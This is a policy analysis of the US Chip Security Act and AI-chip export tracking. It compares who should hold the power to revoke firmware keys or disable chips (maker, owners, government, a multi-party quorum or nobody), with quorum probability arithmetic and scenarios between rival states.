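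The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, and it must help establish whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Rehman objects that the audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The quoted passages do not require a way to disable the chip.

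The chip industry disagrees about whether the tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives told him the company could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is consistent with NVIDIA's 2025 statement, in which the company opposed kill switches but did not mention verifying location.

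By July 2026, senators planned to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) said that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text could appear within days. The Act had not yet become law, but it probably would if it stayed in the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year.

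On the day of Scott's endorsement, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Smuggling is also the main reason to go beyond tracking. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could shut down or limit itself in a forbidden area. If the location check runs in firmware, a later update might add this function, so Congress could approve a tracking system that someone else turns into an off-switch. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by stating who may authorise such an update.

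Beijing denounced the plan to put the three measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This objection applies to US export controls in general. A Chinese buyer would have a more specific worry about a chip that the US government could disable, because the buyer would depend on US goodwill for as long as it used the chip.

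### What owners' consent can and cannot do

Owners usually ask for less than full control. Many complaints from OnePlus owners were about the lack of warning. Operators of AI chips could reasonably ask for notice before any update that burns fuses, the exact floor or key involved, and time to test the update.

A stronger form of consent would let the owner refuse the change. A Caliptra chip can require the owner's signature on its firmware as well as the vendor's, so a coerced or hacked vendor cannot push a release alone. The owner then has to protect its own signing key and act promptly when the vendor's key leaks. A large cloud company could do both, but a university with 200 GPUs might sign whatever the vendor sent, which would give it little protection.

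Owner consent also works badly when the owner is the person the rule is meant to restrain. A smuggler would refuse every update that made a chip easier to trace. And in a rented data centre, the owner may consent to a revocation that stops a customer's work.

### Five possible holders

The table compares five arrangements, assuming in each that a permanent revocation or a higher rollback floor requires the named party's approval and no one else's. In the last column, the chip has no way to make either change.

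| Case | The maker | Each chip's owner | A government | A quorum of several parties | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key leaks | Can revoke it across the fleet | Can revoke it, but some owners will be late | Can revoke it, but needs the maker's advice | Can revoke it once enough holders agree | The chip trusts the key for life |
| An update revokes the wrong key | One error can reach the whole fleet | Careful owners can test it on a few chips | One error can reach the whole fleet | Other holders may notice the error | The chip ignores the revocation |
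| Someone coerces the maker | Can disable the fleet | Owners can refuse | The government may be the one applying pressure | Fails unless enough other holders also give in | The maker can still sign harmful firmware |
| The maker goes bankrupt | The power lapses or passes to whoever buys the keys | Can revoke, but may get no new firmware | Can revoke, but may get no new firmware | Can revoke, but may get no new firmware | The chip runs its last firmware |
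| Smugglers have the chips | They decline the update | They are in control | They decline the update | They decline the update | The chips keep working |
| Rival states use the chips | They must trust the maker's home government | Each controls its own | One can disable the other's chips | Depends on who can block a decision | Neither can disable the other's |

None of these arrangements stops smuggled chips from working, because a smuggler can keep them offline. A licence that expires unless renewed could, but that is a different power with different risks. Smuggling is therefore a poor reason to give a government control over revocation.

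Changing who holds the power to revoke does not solve the problem of a bankrupt maker, because someone still has to sign new firmware. The maker could deposit a spare private key and the source code with a trustee, who would release them if the maker closed. This would keep the fleet usable, but thieves could then steal the key from the trustee as well as from the maker. Splitting the spare key among several trustees would reduce that risk.

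Giving the power to owners limits how many chips one failure can brick. Suppose 20 owners have 50,000 chips each, and anyone who holds the power has a 5 percent chance of bricking every chip under their control this year. The expected loss is 50,000 chips whether the maker or the owners hold the power, but if the maker holds it, there is a 5 percent chance of losing all one million at once. Under the earlier assumptions about prices and deliveries, the expected cost is $3.6 billion if the maker holds the power and about $1.7 billion if the owners do, because the industry can replace smaller losses much sooner. This benefit disappears if all 20 owners install the maker's releases automatically.

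A government's one advantage over a company is that courts and legislatures may be able to hold it to account. But it probably knows less about the firmware, and it may be the party most likely to use revocation for another purpose. Giving nobody the power suits chips with short lives and good physical protection. For a fleet held by many parties, a leaked key that nobody can revoke is too serious a problem, so a quorum is worth examining in more detail.

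### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose that n parties each hold a key and that any k of them can approve a revocation. If each has an independent probability p of being under an attacker's control, the chance that the attacker controls enough of them is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With five holders and p = 5 percent, there are 10 ways for exactly three to be compromised, and each has a probability of 0.05³ × 0.95². That gives 0.113 percent. Adding the cases of four and five brings the total to about 0.12 percent.

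The same formula gives the chance of deadlock. If each holder is unavailable 5 percent of the time, a three-signature rule fails when at least three are unavailable, which also happens 0.12 percent of the time.

| Signatures needed from five holders | Chance that an attacker controls enough holders | Share of the time when too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
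| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A single holder with the same weaknesses would have a 5 percent risk on both counts. To be as hard to abuse as the three-signature rule, it would have to be about 43 times less likely than each member of the quorum to come under an attacker's control. An excellent company might be that secure against hackers if the other members were careless, so a quorum of weak members is not necessarily safer than a single holder.

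Chips that need a licence to run will stop if the key holders cannot agree to issue one, whereas a deadlock over revocation leaves chips running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so all of them would have to withhold licences to disable it. This is the one-signature rule in the table. It makes an accidental shutdown extremely unlikely, but there is a 23 percent chance that at least one holder is compromised and could license a smuggled chip.

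A quorum is also more practical for revocations than for the licences in Petrie's off-switches. The off-switches would need so many licences that only machines could sign them. A maker might revoke a key only a few times in a chip's life, so people would have time to read each request.

### When the holders fail together

These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which they won't if they all use the same signing software. If each holder's total risk stays at 5 percent but 1 percentage point of it comes from a flaw that exposes all five at once, the chance of abuse under the three-signature rule rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Under the five-signature rule, it rises from about one in 3 million to one in 100. Requiring five signatures instead of three then adds almost no protection, because most of the risk comes from the shared flaw.

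Using different signing equipment helps, but holders can still share bad information. If the maker enters the wrong floor in a release and sends all five the same summary, they may all approve the mistake. Each holder should inspect the signed image and test it on real chips. Holders who want to check the code itself would need the source, which a maker may not want to give to competitors or foreign governments.

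A shared government causes a similar problem. If three of the five holders are in the same country, its government can revoke a key by ordering all three to sign, or block any revocation by ordering all three to refuse. Five organisations with separate buildings and staff then offer little more protection from that government than one. Under a three-of-five rule, no country should have more than two holders, so the holders must come from at least three countries. Even that may not be enough if the countries are close allies, or if one can pressure a company through its foreign subsidiary.

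### Votes and vetoes between rival states

Rival states would care most about this last kind of failure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that many states would reject remote disablement controlled by one authority because that would concentrate geopolitical leverage. Sharing control could answer this objection, but Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run. Revocation needs something simpler, and The Update Framework already uses a quorum of offline keys to replace a stolen key, although the parties using it are not usually governments hostile to one another.

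*International Security Applications* describes a voting system for chips that enforce agreed rules on AI development. Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, must sign any change to the rules. Each release expires after a period such as three months, and the chips lock if nothing replaces it. To prevent a deadlock from locking every chip, a smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current release. If the five holders in the table were the approvers, absences would block a rule change 23 percent of the time but an extension only 0.12 percent of the time.

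Requiring unanimous approval stops states from joining together against one member, but it also lets any state veto a security fix. A state that secretly found a way for its own chips to evade the rules could refuse to sign the fix and remain the only one able to evade them. A state that had stolen a signing key would have a similar reason to oppose revoking it. Unanimous approval is therefore better suited to new restrictions than to security fixes.

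Under a k-of-n rule, a decision passes with k of the n votes, so a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block one alone. If a state has fewer, the others could restrict a chip or model used mainly by that state. *International Security Applications* expects major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Smaller states could share a veto.

The rule for extensions can also be abused. If an extension needs only one signature, a state could publicly approve a stricter release while secretly extending the old one in its own data centres. If it needs two of three approvers, any two could demand concessions from the third by threatening to let its chips lock. Chips that report their firmware version would expose some secret extensions, but a state could claim to have lost the chips that didn't report.

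Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and they list joint off-switches among the ways to make it more stable. An off-switch does less damage than a missile, but it could tempt a state to act earlier, and if it were permanent, the chips could not be restored once the dispute was over. A licence that the parties can renew is therefore much safer for this purpose than a fuse that disables the chips for good.

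Rivals could also agree that nobody will have the power to revoke. Their chips would report on how they are used, and a state that saw another cheating would respond by means other than disabling chips. *International Security Applications* considers this probably more stable than rules built into the chips, because a state that discovers cheating can leave the agreement at once instead of first having to remove restrictions from its own hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready.

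Even advocates of a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work may not need switches inside the chip. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate data-centre controls as technically ready but say that mechanisms built into the hardware have no working prototypes. They also acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development.

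### Separate powers to propose, veto and delay

Revocation does not have to be a single power. The maker is usually the best party to propose one, because it knows which images a key has signed and can prepare the replacement. Independent holders can then approve or veto it, and each owner can delay it on their own chips while testing the new firmware. Petrie and Aarne describe a flexible basis for this, in which different kinds of update need different numbers of signatures. A leaked key might then lead to the following steps:

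1. The maker announces the leak and sends out firmware signed with a new key. The old key still works, so owners can go back if the release is faulty.
2. The maker alone can order a temporary block on the old key. The block ends after 30 days unless the other holders confirm it.
3. Each owner can postpone the permanent change for up to 14 days.
4. Three of five holders approve the permanent change, and the chip burns the fuse only after it has started from the new firmware.

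A coerced maker could still cause an outage under this scheme, but it could not brick the fleet alone. The temporary block must be stored somewhere that the chip can later change, so an attacker with physical access might remove it early. The block would therefore mainly protect against remote attacks. The chip would also need a trustworthy clock to know when the 30 days had passed.

The maker's role needs a limit too. If every permanent revocation required the maker's signature and those of any two of four other holders, the chance of abuse would fall from 0.12 to 0.07 percent at the same 5 percent rates. But the chance that the process is blocked would rise from 0.12 to about 5 percent, because it would stop whenever the maker was unavailable. If the maker went bankrupt, permanent revocation would become impossible. Another holder should therefore be able to propose a revocation when the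 maker has not answered for a set time.

Shared control also needs a rule for signatories who don't respond, which Ansari lists as an open question. Counting silence as refusal lets one absent signatory block a decision that needs everyone's approval, while counting it as approval lets an attacker get a revocation through by cutting the signatories' network connections. A sensible rule would treat silence as approval for a reversible step, such as the temporary block, and as refusal for a permanent one, such as burning a fuse.

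The list of holders will also have to change, since companies close and governments fall out with each other. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who can approve later updates. An attacker who controlled a quorum even once could use such an update to remove the honest holders and keep control permanently. Changing the list should therefore require more signatures, perhaps four of five, than revoking a key does, and a long delay during which owners can object.

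Finally, designers can make one thing impossible for anyone to revoke. On Thor, it is the last key. Petrie and Aarne suggest a fallback, a minimal set of rules under which the chip always runs, though more slowly, whatever the holders decide. This would protect an owner from a hostile quorum. However, any security hole in the fallback would stay open unless the owner agreed to fix it, and if the fallback allowed too much computing power, a smuggler would be content to use it.
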